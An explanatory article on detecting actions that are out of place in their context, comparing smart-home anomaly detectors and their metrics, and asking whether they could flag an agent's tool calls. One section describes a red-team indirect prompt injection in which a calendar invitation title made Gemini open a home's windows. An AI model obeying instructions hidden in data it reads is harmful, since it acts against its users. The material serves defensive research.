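# Detecting AI agent actions that do not fit their context: what smart-home intrusion detection can and cannot offer

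## What makes an action abnormal in its context

A contextual anomaly is an event that is ordinary in itself but out of place in the situation where it occurs. The usual example in smart-home security research is a front door with an electronic lock. It is normal for the lock to open when a resident comes home from work, but something is probably wrong if it opens at eleven in the morning when the house is empty. *ARGUS* (Rieger, Miettinen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is hard to detect. An intruder who has broken into the lock maker's cloud service can send the same unlock command as the resident's phone app, through the same service, and the network traffic can be identical. The two cases can then be distinguished only by the state of the rest of the house, which a filter that inspects commands one by one does not take into account.

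An AI agent's actions can also look normal when they are security incidents. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. A tool call is a request to a device or program, made of a tool name and arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a text. People ask agents to send emails, delete files and adjust thermostats every day. The same calls are security incidents when an agent makes them because a stranger secretly gave it an instruction.

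### Rare in itself, or rare in its context

*A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) distinguishes point anomalies from contextual anomalies. A point anomaly has values that stand out from the rest of the data, such as a reading of 5 when normal readings lie between 1 and 2. A contextual anomaly can have exactly the same values as a normal record but is abnormal because of its context. In an example from *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025), a "send mail" log line is routine unless it comes before the line that starts the mail service. According to *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026), rapid course changes may be suspicious in a ship whose deep draught restricts its movement, although unrestricted ships follow similar tracks all the time.

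Probability notation makes the distinction exact. Here, p(action) is the share of all events that are a given action, and p(action | context) is its share of events in one particular context. In an invented example, a household's log holds 10,000 events, of which 200 are unlockings of the front door, so p(unlock) is 0.02, which is unremarkable. Of the 400 events that occurred while a resident was arriving, 180 were unlockings, so p(unlock | arriving) is 0.45. Of the 4,000 events that occurred while the house was empty, one was an unlocking, so p(unlock | empty) is 0.00025. A detector that uses p(action | context) can single out the unlocking in the empty house, whereas one that uses only p(action) treats all 200 unlockings alike.

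An action can also be rare overall but normal in its context. A family may switch its heating to holiday mode only once a year, so p(action) is tiny, but the switch is expected in the hour when they leave for a fortnight. A detector that flags actions with low p(action) would raise a false alarm here, which using p(action | context) instead would avoid.

*Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) adds a restriction that is easy to miss. It divides the attributes of each record into contextual ones, which describe the surroundings, and behavioural ones, which describe what happened, and counts only odd behaviour as an anomaly. A record with strange surroundings and fitting behaviour should raise no alarm. Not every detector keeps to this. The probability of seeing an action and a context together is

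p(action, context) = p(context) × p(action | context),

and a system that scores the whole combination will react when either factor is small. Rieger and colleagues expect this of their own smart-home detector: it would alert the residents to a flood, because a flooded house is itself an abnormal state. In a home that is a welcome side effect. It would be much less welcome in a setting where unfamiliar situations are common and harmless.

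These probabilities also depend on what the log contains. If it records the time of day but not whether anyone is at home, the detector cannot compute p(unlock | empty), and it groups the burglar's unlocking with every other late-morning unlocking.

### From anomaly to attack

In a smart home, the locks, lights, heating and sensors communicate over a network. The home's control plane consists of the apps, cloud services and automation software that send commands to those devices. In a contextual attack, as Rieger and colleagues define it, the attacker takes over part of the control plane and uses it to trigger legitimate actions in a situation where the user does not want them. A weak or default password on the cloud account, or malware on the resident's phone, may be enough to do this without breaking into the devices themselves. The attacker could then turn on a smart stove, for example,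 and create a fire hazard.

Rieger and colleagues use three sorts of context to tell abnormal actions from normal ones: the surroundings (temperature, light, noise, time of day), the people (asleep or awake, present or absent) and the states of the other devices. Accidents can leave the same traces as attacks. For example, a heating system that fails during a winter holiday puts the house in an abnormal state without an attacker.

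Whether an action is an anomaly depends on how often it happens, but whether it is an attack depends on what the user wants. If a resident at the office unlocks the door for a plumber, the action is a contextual anomaly but not an attack. A household that lets in a dog walker at eleven every morning inadvertently trains its detector to treat the door opening at that time as normal, even when nobody is home. A detector of this kind will therefore raise false alarms and miss attacks even if it models the household perfectly, and one has to count both kinds of error.

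### Counting the mistakes

A detector typically gives each event an anomaly score, a number for how poorly the event fits the learned model of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a test contains 20 attacks and 1,000 benign events, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign events | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

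The false-positive rate is the share of benign events that raise an alarm, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 18 out of 28, or 64 percent. Many papers also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.75 in this example.

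Recall depends only on the top row of the table, and the false-positive rate depends only on the bottom row. Precision depends on both rows, so it changes with the proportion of attacks in the data even when the detector stays the same.

All four figures also change with the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector catch more attacks and raise more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign event. The test above has 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 such pairs. If the attack scores higher in 19,400 of them, the AUROC is 0.97. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC does not guarantee that anyone has found a usable threshold, which determines the alarms a resident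 receives.

### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that text in a calendar invitation could make Gemini, Google's AI assistant, operate the devices in a user's home. The attack used indirect prompt injection. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes this as hiding malicious instructions in outside data, such as emails, documents or calendar invitations, that an AI system then reads.

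Gemini uses a central model to plan how to answer a request and hand parts of the work to specialised modules, such as those for the calendar, email and smart home. As safeguards, Google had allowed only the central model to start modules and had kept each module's working context private. But modules return their output to the central model, and the calendar module's output includes event titles, which anyone who sends an invitation can write.

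The attacker sent a calendar invitation whose title contained an instruction. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar module passed the title to the central model along with the rest. The instruction told the assistant to wait, so nothing happened until the user thanked Gemini for the answer. The smart-home module then opened the windows. With other invitations, it switched on the boiler or the lights.

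Nassi and colleagues ran these tests on their own accounts, so nobody was attacked unknowingly, but they targeted Google's live product and filmed the results. The attacker needed the victim's email address and no special equipment. The attack works only if the victim's calendar accepts the invitation. Users can restrict whose invitations appear automatically, but Nassi and colleagues think that most people keep the default setting.

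Three of the 14 attack scenarios targeted home devices. To rate the scenarios, the paper adapts a risk standard from the car industry, which combines the worst harm an attack could do with how easily someone could carry it out. It rates opening the windows as a critical risk, since a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the residents, and attacks on the boiler and the lights as high risks. The paper reports that 73 percent of the threats fall between high and critical, though its listed ratings give ten out of 14, or 71 percent, a negligible difference.

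Their estimate of the risk that would remain after countermeasures deserves more caution. With their proposed defences, the risk drops to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights. This rests on six scores, each from 0 to 3, for how hard the attack would then be. The scores average 1.17 and the category "unlikely" ends at 1.2, so one extra point on any score would make the attack "moderately likely" and return the windows to high risk. The researchers assigned these scores by judgement and did not test the defences.

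The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its response. In a statement reprinted in the paper, Google lists confirmation requests for sensitive operations, including control of devices, as well as classifiers that filter out malicious instructions and stricter handling of links. Google says it reran the original prompts and many variations to check the fixes. It also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

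After these fixes, Yair's company, SafeBreach, found that text in phone notifications could also carry instructions to Gemini. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google confirmed a mitigation in November 2025. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

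Of Google's measures, the confirmation request is the most directly related to context. It leaves the judgement to the user, who alone knows whether the action is wanted. But each request takes a moment's attention, and people who see many of them may stop reading them. A detector that could recognise out-of-context actions by itself would spare users most of these requests.

### Norms and habits

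Smart-home security took from privacy theory the idea that the setting decides whether an act is acceptable. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) addresses surveillance in public places, which older theories of privacy handled unsatisfactorily. It proposes a benchmark called contextual integrity, which requires the collection and spread of information to suit the context and follow its norms. Some norms govern what it is appropriate to reveal, and others govern where the information may go next. In an example from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005), it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. If the doctor then passed the same medical information on to the patient's employer, that would break the norms about where it may go.

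*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) turned part of this theory into formal logic. Its rules depend on whom the information is about, how it travels, and what has happened before or must happen afterwards. Rieger and colleagues cite this version as their inspiration and apply the idea to devices, so whether an unlock action is acceptable depends on the setting.

Contextual integrity is about norms, or what ought to happen, but a model trained on a household's log learns only what the residents usually do. If they regularly heat the house with the windows open, the model may well classify that as normal, as Rieger and colleagues acknowledge. In a home with settled routines, habits are a fairly good guide to what the residents want. This is much less clear for an agent, whose users may ask for something new every day.

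The Gemini case shows a further difficulty. A resident who is at home, awake and chatting with an assistant might well open a window, so a smart-home detector might have found nothing unusual in the state of the house. The action was abnormal because it did not fit the conversation, in which the user had asked about a calendar and said thank you. Smart-home detectors learn which actions normally go with which states of a house. Can a model trained this way also catch an agent's misplaced tool calls, and what would have to count as the state?

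## How a smart-home detector learns normal behaviour

ARGUS represents the state of a house as a list of numbers, one for each device or sensor. Rieger and colleagues turn a household's log into such lists and train a neural network to reproduce the ones that occur in ordinary life. When the network reproduces a new list badly, something unusual has probably happened. Other detectors describe the house differently, and each can detect only what its description includes.

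### From status updates to numbers

ARGUS collects its data through Home Assistant, an open-source program that connects devices from many manufacturers and lets residents control them in one place. When a lamp comes on or a temperature changes, the device reports the change to Home Assistant, and ARGUS adds it to a chronological log. "Device" is a broad term here, and in one test home it covers a sun sensor, whether a phone is charging, and an automation called "dinner lights".

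States such as "unlocked" and "18.2 °C" are not comparable, so ARGUS converts each of them to a number between 0 and 1. If a device has a limited set of states, ARGUS numbers them from 1 upwards and divides by how many there are:

value of state i = i / (number of states)

ARGUS encodes the states of a two-state lock as 0.5 for locked and 1 for unlocked. It reserves 0 for any state that did not occur during training.

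For continuous readings, ARGUS takes the lowest and highest values from the training data, S_min and S_max, and divides the range between them into ten equal buckets. Bucket i, with i running from 0 to 9, covers the readings from

S_min + i × (S_max − S_min) / 10 to S_min + (i + 1) × (S_max − S_min) / 10,

and every reading in that bucket becomes i/10. If the training temperatures ran from 15 to 25 °C, then 18.2 °C falls into bucket 3 and becomes 0.3, as does 18.9 °C. The paper reserves 0 for unseen readings too, but its formula also assigns 0 to the lowest bucket. Taken literally, this makes a reading that never occurred in training look the same as an ordinary cold day.

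A status update concerns only one device, whereas the context consists mostly of the others. ARGUS therefore rebuilds the state of the whole home at every event, using the latest known value for each device:

event = [state of device 1, state of device 2, …, state of device N]

The detector then cuts the chain of events into windows of 16. Each event has one number per device, and the test homes had between 18 and 40 devices, so a window holds between 288 and 640 numbers.

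Each window covers a fixed number of events, so its duration varies. Rieger and colleagues give 3,000 events a day as an example of a busy home, where 16 events would take less than eight minutes on average. On a quiet night they could take much longer. The encoding contains no timestamps. The network can infer the time of day from entries such as the sun sensor, but it has no direct measure of how long a tap has been running.

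### Compressing and rebuilding a window

The network is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the input into fewer numbers, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. The encoder has two layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process the events in order and carry information from each event to the next. The first layer has 256 units and the second has 64. The decoder has the same layers in reverse order.

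The network has to pass up to 640 numbers through a layer of 64, so it cannot copy them all and has to rely on regularities. For example, if the hall light always comes on when the front door opens in the evening, the network can store one fact and derive the other.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the true numbers x and the rebuilt numbers x̂. For a window of L events and N devices,

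MSE = 1 / (L × N) × Σ (x − x̂)²,

where the sum runs over all L × N numbers. The training data are the first seven days of a household's normal life, so the network learns only regularities that hold in that household. When a new window breaks them, the decoder derives the wrong values, usually ones closer to what it met in training. The error is then large. ARGUS uses this error as its anomaly score and compares it with a threshold that it recalculates every day.

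A detector trained only on benign data needs no examples of attacks, which few households could supply. *Behavior-Based Anomaly Detection in Access and Usage Control for Smart Home Environments* (Alajramy, 2025) compared a model trained on labelled anomalies with models that needed no labels. The model trained on labelled anomalies reached 95 percent accuracy, but the others were more practical for real homes, where labelled anomalies are scarce or absent.

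An invented home with three devices shows the arithmetic. It has a presence sensor (away = 0.5, home = 1), a lock (locked = 0.5, unlocked = 1) and a thermometer with the buckets described above. To keep the numbers few, a window has three events instead of 16. Suppose that the trained network rebuilds two windows as follows:

| Event | True values (presence, lock, temperature) | Rebuilt values |
|---|---|---|
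| *Homecoming* | | |
| House empty and locked | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.31 |
| Resident arrives | 1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.97, 0.53, 0.30 |
| Door unlocks | 1, 1, 0.3 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.31 |
| *Break-in* | | |
| House empty and locked | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.53, 0.50, 0.39 |
| Temperature falls | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.60, 0.52, 0.31 |
| Door unlocks | 0.5, 1, 0.3 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.31 |

For the homecoming, the nine squared differences add up to 0.0045, so the anomaly score is 0.0045 / 9 = 0.0005. For the break-in, they add up to 0.1916, which gives a score of 0.0213, about 43 times as high. Each value in the break-in is familiar on its own, since the house is often empty and the door is often unlocked. But in the training data, the door was unlocked only when a resident was at home, so the network reconstructs the resident as more present than the sensor reported and the door as less unlocked.

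Averaging over a large window can hide a small anomaly. In this small example, nearly all of the break-in's error comes from two numbers, each off by 0.3, which together add 0.18 to the sum. In a window of 640 numbers, they would add only 0.18 / 640 = 0.0003 to the score, less than the score of the ordinary homecoming. A real attack may disturb more of the reconstruction, and Rieger and colleagues found that attacks scored clearly higher than benign events in their test homes. Still, a single misplaced action has to stand out against the reconstruction noise of the entire house, which gets harder with every added device.

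The order of events also matters. For one test home, Rieger and colleagues replaced the GRU layers with ordinary layers, which have no memory from one event to the next. Recall fell from 100 to 87 percent, even though they had chosen the simpler network's threshold to suit the test data.

### Markov chains: which state can follow which

A Markov chain is a simpler model of a household. It lists the possible states and records how often each one follows another. *6thSense* (Sikder, Aksu and Uluagac, 2017) used this idea to detect apps that misuse the sensors of a single smart device, such as its gyroscope or light sensor. The model covers nine sensors, according to Florida International University's project page. *Aegis* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2019) then applied the idea to whole homes. It gives the example of someone walking from the bedroom to the hallway. The bedroom motion sensor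 responds first, then the door opens, then the hallway sensors respond, and finally the bedroom goes quiet. Nobody can get from the first step to the last without opening the door, so a log that jumps straight from one to the other suggests a fault or an attack.

The extended version is *Aegis+*, by Sikder, Babun and Uluagac (2021), in *Aegis+*. It gives every sensor and device a 1 if it is active and a 0 if it is not, so a home with n of them has 2ⁿ possible states. The probability of moving from state i to state j is

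P(i → j) = N(i → j) / N(i),

where N(i) counts how often the home was in state i during training and N(i → j) how often state j came next. If the invented home above was empty and locked 40 times, and the next event was always a resident's arrival, then P(empty and locked → empty and unlocked) = 0/40 = 0. Aegis+ treats a transition with probability zero as malicious.

A transition with a count of zero may be normal behaviour that has not happened yet. With 24 devices, the most in the paper's timing tests, there are about 16.8 million possible states, while the whole study recorded about 85,000 events. Rieger and colleagues object that a model based on whole-home states cannot learn that two devices are unrelated. Suppose a resident has often switched on the study lamp, but never while the dishwasher was running. An autoencoder can rate this as only slightly unusual, because it may have learned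 that the lamp and the dishwasher vary independently, whereas a table of whole-home states has no entry for it.

Aegis+ also records only whether each numerical reading has changed since the last one, so it can't distinguish a rise of one degree from a rise of ten. Because the next state in the chain depends only on the current one, the chain doesn't count repetitions, and a light that goes on and off thirty times in a minute produces only normal transitions.

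To test Aegis+, researchers had 20 people use smart homes in three layouts for 15 days, and added malicious apps and faulty devices. With one authorised user, between 5 and 10 percent of benign activities raised an alarm, and the system missed up to 4 percent of malicious ones. Aegis+ then prompted users to mark false alarms and retrained on their answers, which reduced false alarms to between 3 and 7 percent and missed malicious activities to between 0 and 2 percent. Accuracy was lower in homes with more users. With four users in a two-storey home, 13 percent of benign activities raised an alarm before retraining and 6 percent afterwards. The accuracy of "over 95%" given in the abstract therefore applies to the easier settings. The earlier Aegis study, with 15 users and more than 55,000 events, also reported accuracy over 95 percent.

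In one Aegis+ experiment, accuracy depended heavily on which sensors were available. It dropped to 61 percent in the two-storey home without the motion sensors, but stayed between 85 and 91 percent across the layouts without the temperature sensors. Motion, unlike temperature, is part of the context of almost everything people do at home.

*Detecting and Identifying Faulty IoT Devices in Smart Home with Context Extraction* (Choi, Jeoung and colleagues, 2018) presents DICE, a system for finding faulty devices. DICE also uses a Markov chain, but over longer units. According to Rieger and colleagues, each state is the set of all sensor values that occurred within one minute. This smooths over small differences in timing, but DICE cannot distinguish a light that someone switched on from one that flickered for most of the minute, because both produce the same set.

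### Rules that a person can read

Some of a smart home's normal behaviour can be learned from its installed apps, before any logs are recorded. If an app starts a fan when the carbon dioxide reading reaches 950, then a fan that starts in fresh air is suspicious from the first day. Fu, Zeng and Du (2021) based their detector, *HAWatcher*, on this kind of knowledge.

HAWatcher uses two kinds of rule. One links an event to a later event. For example, when the motion sensor responds, the light should come on within 60 seconds. The other links an event to a state. For example, when a plug reports high power use, its switch should be on. The system derives some rules directly from the code of the installed apps. It then proposes many more based on the types of the devices and the rooms they are in, and keeps those that pass a statistical test on the household's log at the 95 percent level. If a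 rule from the log conflicts with an app's code, HAWatcher follows the code.

In the largest of four test homes, with 23 devices, 17 apps and two residents, HAWatcher proposed 2,398 candidate rules and tested them on three weeks of events. Of these, 146 passed the test and 130 remained after the comparison with the apps. Some candidates pass only because the log is short. For a while, HAWatcher kept a rule that a certain door was always closed when a certain sensor reported high humidity, and dropped it only when the residents broke the pattern on days 11 and 12. With three days of training data, HAWatcher raised 212 false alarms in the test week. This fell to 15 false alarms with nine days of data and four with 15 days.

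Fu and colleagues then simulated 24 kinds of attack and malfunction in this home by inserting or deleting events, issuing unwanted commands and unplugging devices. Average recall was 94 percent and average precision 98 percent. There were four false alarms in 9,756 events, a rate of 0.04 percent. Two arose because the residents stood outside their front door for more than a minute before opening it, and two because they left it open for a while. Nine further alarms came from sensors that reported late. Fu and colleagues reasonably count these as correct detections of a malfunction, but for a resident who only wants to detect burglars, they would bring the number of false alarms to 13.

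Readable rules are also easy to update. When the researchers changed five automations, HAWatcher took the new rules from the apps and raised no false alarms, while a detector trained only on the log raised between 10 and 30 for each change. However, HAWatcher needs information about what each device is and what the apps do. Rieger and colleagues point out that some residents of their test homes had built their own sensors, which had no app to analyse. HAWatcher also reduces each numerical reading to "high" or "low", proposes rules only for devices in the same room, and cannot learn slow effects, such as an air conditioner's effect on the temperature an hour later.

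### Commands alone, and commands with their timing

A one-class classifier draws a boundary around normal examples and treats everything outside it as abnormal. Amraoui and Zouari applied a one-class support vector machine (SVM) to the commands that devices receive. According to Rieger and colleagues, it ignores sensor values. It can therefore flag an odd command to a lamp, but not someone walking through an empty house, who triggers only a motion sensor.

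*Make Your Home Safe* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SmartGuard, which adds the timing that ARGUS lacks. Its input is a sequence of actions, each with a timestamp, a device and a control, such as "air conditioner: switch on". Like ARGUS, it is an autoencoder, but it uses a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to relate every action in a sequence to every other one. For each action, it encodes the place in the sequence, the hour, the day of the week and the time until the next action on the same device. The encoding therefore differs between a half-hour shower and a two-hour one, and between a water valve that opens at breakfast and one that opens at two in the morning.

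SmartGuard makes two further changes to handle uneven habits. People switch on lights every day but may use the oven only at weekends, and an autoencoder reconstructs rare actions badly simply because it has seen few examples of them. After a few rounds of ordinary training, SmartGuard therefore hides the actions with the highest errors and trains the network to fill them in. It performed best when it hid 40 percent of each sequence. Some actions, such as putting on music on a whim, remain unpredictable, so SmartGuard gives them less weight in the anomaly score. This reduces false alarms, but Xiao and colleagues found that it also makes the detector miss slightly more anomalies, as one would expect if some attacks involve actions that residents perform unpredictably.

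The researchers tested SmartGuard on three datasets, each covering about a month, with 33 to 36 devices and 141 to 234 controls. Two datasets were public. For the third, three volunteers lived in an apartment and played the parts of a man, a woman and a child. The researchers then inserted ten types of abnormal behaviour. Recall ranged from 92 to 99.9 percent. The F1 scores imply a precision between 96 and 99.5 percent, but precision depends on how many anomalies the researchers inserted. The detection threshold is a better guide to how SmartGuard would behave in a real home. It was set so that 95 percent of the normal validation sequences scored below it, which means about one in 20 of them would be flagged as abnormal.

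### Why the figures cannot be ranked

These results are not directly comparable because the papers count different things. HAWatcher's false-alarm rate is a share of all events, Aegis+'s is a share of benign activities, and SmartGuard scores whole sequences. One false alarm in 1,000 events is a rate of 0.1 percent, but if the same events are grouped into 100 sequences of ten, the rate is 1 percent. Aegis+ also reverses the usual labels by treating benign activity as "positive", so its "false negatives" are false positives in the other papers.

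The attacks differ too, since each team invented its own. Several teams compared their systems with a one-class SVM, and its results give an idea of how much these differences matter. Its precision was 17 percent in Fu and colleagues' home and 96 percent in one of Rieger and colleagues' homes, with recall of 45 and 53 percent respectively. The two versions had different inputs and thresholds, so they are not quite the same detector, but the gap in precision is larger than most of the differences the papers report between systems.

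Xiao and colleagues ran several detectors on the same data, which is a fairer comparison. Their table for the volunteers' apartment gives these values for recall, in percent:

| Anomaly | Aegis | One-class SVM | ARGUS | SmartGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device operated far too often, such as a flickering light | 29.0 | 54.0 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Actions that do not belong together | 44.3 | 60.4 | 56.7 | 97.5 |
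| Action at the wrong time | 56.5 | 35.1 | 53.1 | 99.6 |
| Action that lasts too long | 78.0 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 99.8 |

ARGUS, which caught every attack in its own paper's main tests, missed about half of the anomalies of three types here. These results largely fit what each system can represent. The Markov chain does badly on flickering, which consists of normal transitions, and ARGUS does badly on timing, which its encoding omits. When Xiao and colleagues removed the timing information from SmartGuard, its F1 score on the last three types fell from at least 0.98 to about 0.68, close to ARGUS's score.

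Aegis has no representation of duration, yet it caught 78 percent of the actions that lasted too long. This may be because a detector that flags everything new will catch many anomalies by accident. In one of the public datasets, Aegis caught 97 percent of these actions, but its F1 score there was only 0.45, which implies that about seven in ten of its alarms were false.

This comparison is biased towards SmartGuard. Xiao and colleagues chose anomalies of time and duration, which they had designed SmartGuard to detect, and they ran the competing systems themselves. Their data are sequences of device controls, whereas Rieger and colleagues designed ARGUS for the continuously updated state of a whole house. The table is good evidence that a detector misses anomalies in information its encoding leaves out, but weaker evidence that SmartGuard would be the best choice for a particular home.

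### A fixed list of devices, a few states and a routine

These detectors all rely on the same three properties of a home. The first is that the list of devices is known in advance. Each position in ARGUS's input belongs to one device, so adding a lamp requires enlarging the network and retraining it. SmartGuard's decoder assigns probability only to the controls in its training data, so a new control gets none. Aegis+ and HAWatcher can get some information about a new device from its apps, but Fu and colleagues still describe adapting to new devices and changed habits as an important open problem.

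Each device also has few states, or the detector reduces them to a few. A temperature becomes one of ten buckets in ARGUS, "high" or "low" in HAWatcher, and "changed" or "unchanged" in Aegis+. This loses little, because a degree more or less seldom decides whether an action is suspicious. ARGUS gives every unseen state of a device the same reserved value, 0. That value never appears in training, so the network has no basis for distinguishing a harmless new setting from a dangerous one. A 0 also may not raise an alarm, because for a device with 20 states it differs from the first known state by only 0.05, which hardly affects the error.

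Finally, residents repeat their routines, so a home keeps returning to a small part of its enormous number of possible states. One or two weeks of data can therefore be enough to train a detector. The detectors work less well when the routine changes. Guests produce new patterns that Aegis+ may report as malicious, and Rieger and colleagues say that ARGUS needs retraining if more people move in.

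An agent's tools may have none of these properties. A thermostat has a few dozen temperature settings, but an email tool accepts any recipient and any text, and most of the messages it sends will be new.

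## How the alarm threshold is set and what the false-alarm figures show

ARGUS's threshold has to keep false alarms rare, because Rieger and colleagues expect people who receive too many to ignore them or switch the detector off. ARGUS recalculates the threshold daily because reconstruction errors vary between homes and from day to day, so a fixed threshold would suit few households for long.

### A threshold that moves every day

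The calculation has two steps. ARGUS first takes E(d), the reconstruction errors of all events on day d, and computes a candidate:

C(d) = max(E(d)) + β × (max(E(d)) − min(E(d)))

The candidate lies above the day's highest score by a margin. With β = 0.2, the margin is a fifth of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. ARGUS then mixes the candidate with the previous threshold:

T(d) = α × T(d−1) + (1 − α) × C(d)

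With α = 0.8, the old threshold makes up 80 percent of the new one. T(d) applies on day d + 1.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.0100 on the morning of day 1, a quiet day. On day 2, someone attacks the house, and the attack scores 0.0504.

| Day | Lowest score | Highest score | Candidate | Threshold for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (quiet) | 0.0004 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 + 0.2 × 0.0060 = 0.0076 | 0.8 × 0.0100 + 0.2 × 0.0076 = 0.0095 |
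| 2 (attack) | 0.0004 | 0.0504 | 0.0504 + 0.2 × 0.0500 = 0.0604 | 0.8 × 0.0095 + 0.2 × 0.0604 = 0.0197 |

ARGUS detects the attack on day 2 because its score of 0.0504 is far above the threshold of 0.0095. But E(d) includes every event of the day, even those that raised an alarm, so the attack doubles the threshold for day 3. A subtler attack with a score of 0.015 would have raised an alarm on day 1 or 2 but goes unnoticed on day 3. If the following days are like day 1, the threshold falls to 0.0173 on day 4, 0.0153 on day 5 and 0.0138 on day 6, when ARGUS can detect the subtler attack again.

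Leaving flagged events out of E(d) would prevent this. But it would also stop false alarms from raising the threshold, and much of the reason for adjusting the threshold is to raise it after harmless but unusual days. A resident would have to tell ARGUS which alarms were real for it to separate them from the false ones.

Quiet periods have the opposite effect. If the residents go away and there are ten days like day 1 in a row, the threshold falls from 0.0100 to 0.0079. An event that scores 0.009 on an ordinary busy day would then cause a false alarm, which it would not have done before the residents left.

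### Six threshold rules in one home

Rieger and colleagues compared their rule with simpler ones in Home 5, a shared home with four residents. All values are percentages.

| Rule | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the daily maximums in training, fixed | 0.1 | 37.5 | 100 |
| Previous day's mean plus one standard deviation | 5.9 | 0.7 | 100 |
| Previous day's maximum | 0.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
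| ARGUS with α = 0 (candidate only) | 0.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| ARGUS with α = 1 (first threshold kept for good) | 0.002 | 94.7 | 99.9 |
| ARGUS | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |

The second rule raises too many false alarms to be practical. At its false-positive rate of 5.9 percent, a home with 3,000 events a day would get 177 false alarms daily. A high rate is expected because about 16 percent of values in any bell-shaped distribution lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. The previous day's maximum works better as a threshold. Even without the margin and the smoothing, it catches every attack with a precision of 87.8 percent. Those two additions account for the remaining 12 points of precision.

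The table contains errors. The first and third rules have the same false-positive rate and recall but very different precision, which is impossible on the same data, even allowing for rounding. The other rows imply about one attack event for every 2,400 benign ones. At that ratio, the false-positive rate for the previous day's maximum should be about 0.006 percent instead of 0.1 percent, which makes the simple rule look even better.

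A larger problem is that the paper gives two values for α. The description of the system sets it to 0.8. *Poster* (Rieger, Chilese and colleagues, 2023), a conference summary of the same work, also uses 0.8. However, according to the discussion of the table above, ARGUS performed best with α = 0.2, and 0.2 also did best in 400 experiments in Home 4, reported in an appendix. Someone may have swapped α and 1 − α in one place. But the paper's formula and its account of the rows for α = 0 and α = 1 use the same convention, so α = 0.2 would be a different rule from α = 0.8.

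The choice of α matters most on the day after an attack, when a repeat of the same attack could be caught with α = 0.8 but missed with α = 0.2. Suppose the old threshold is T and the lowest score is close to zero. An attack with score M then produces a candidate threshold of about 1.2M. With α = 0.8, the next threshold is 0.8T + 0.24M, and the repeated attack raises an alarm if M is at least about 5 percent above T. With α = 0.2, the next threshold is 0.2T + 0.96M, and the repeated attack raises an alarm only if M is more than five times T. According to the paper, smoothing limits the influence of a single day, which fits α = 0.8 much better.

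Checking the program's code would settle the question, but Rieger and colleagues released only their data. The 400 experiments also raise the possibility that the team tuned α and β on the same recordings it used to measure performance, since the paper mentions no separate data for tuning. Such tuning usually makes results look somewhat better than they would be in a new home.

### Five homes and eight kinds of attack

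For the main evaluation, Rieger and colleagues equipped five homes with sensors and devices that the residents used every day. After the week of training, they tested ARGUS on the rest of each log, which in Home 1 meant 80 days without retraining. The event counts below come from the notes they published with the dataset.

| Home | Residents | Events in the log | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
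| 1 | One, in a room of a shared apartment | 2,599,292 | 0.03% |
| 2 | One, in an apartment | 362,744 | 0 |
| 3 | Four | 16,952 | 0 |
| 4 | Four | 311,111 | 0 |
| 5 | Four | 459,670 | 0 |

Recall was 100 percent throughout, and precision was 99.22 percent in Home 1 and 100 percent elsewhere.

The results showing zero false alarms are not equally strong evidence. Home 3 produced fewer than 17,000 events, including those from the training week. Even if events were independent, zero false alarms in 17,000 events would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.02 percent. The paper's plot of the threshold for Home 5 covers only days 8 to 12, which suggests that the test there lasted five days. Home 1, a single room, provides the only long test with a measurable error rate.

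The results cover eight scripted attacks. In three of them, the team opened the door, switched on lights or caused movement while nobody was home. In the others, it switched on lights at night, made a light flicker, ran the heating with the windows open, and faked a fire with the windows open and with them closed. A ninth attack, switching off the camera in an empty home, is listed but has no results. Each kind of attack leaves a clear signature in the log, and the team that designed the detector also chose the attacks.

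According to the text, the researchers attacked only Homes 1, 2 and 5 and used Homes 3 and 4 to count false alarms in shared households. But the results include two kinds of attack in Home 3 and seven in Home 4, all detected perfectly. The team may have inserted artificial events into these two logs afterwards. The dataset's notes recommend this method to other researchers because the published logs contain only benign events.

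Which account is right matters for the case that motivates the project, a door that opens while everyone is out. The results list this attack only for Homes 1 and 4. If the researchers did not attack Home 4, the only evidence on this attack comes from Home 1, which is one person's room. None of the five device lists includes a smart lock, so the test presumably consisted of a door sensor reporting an open door. Home 5 was supposed to test the full system under complex conditions, but its device list has no presence sensor, and the results include only three kinds of attack there. One of them is heating with the windows open, although the device list has no window sensor.

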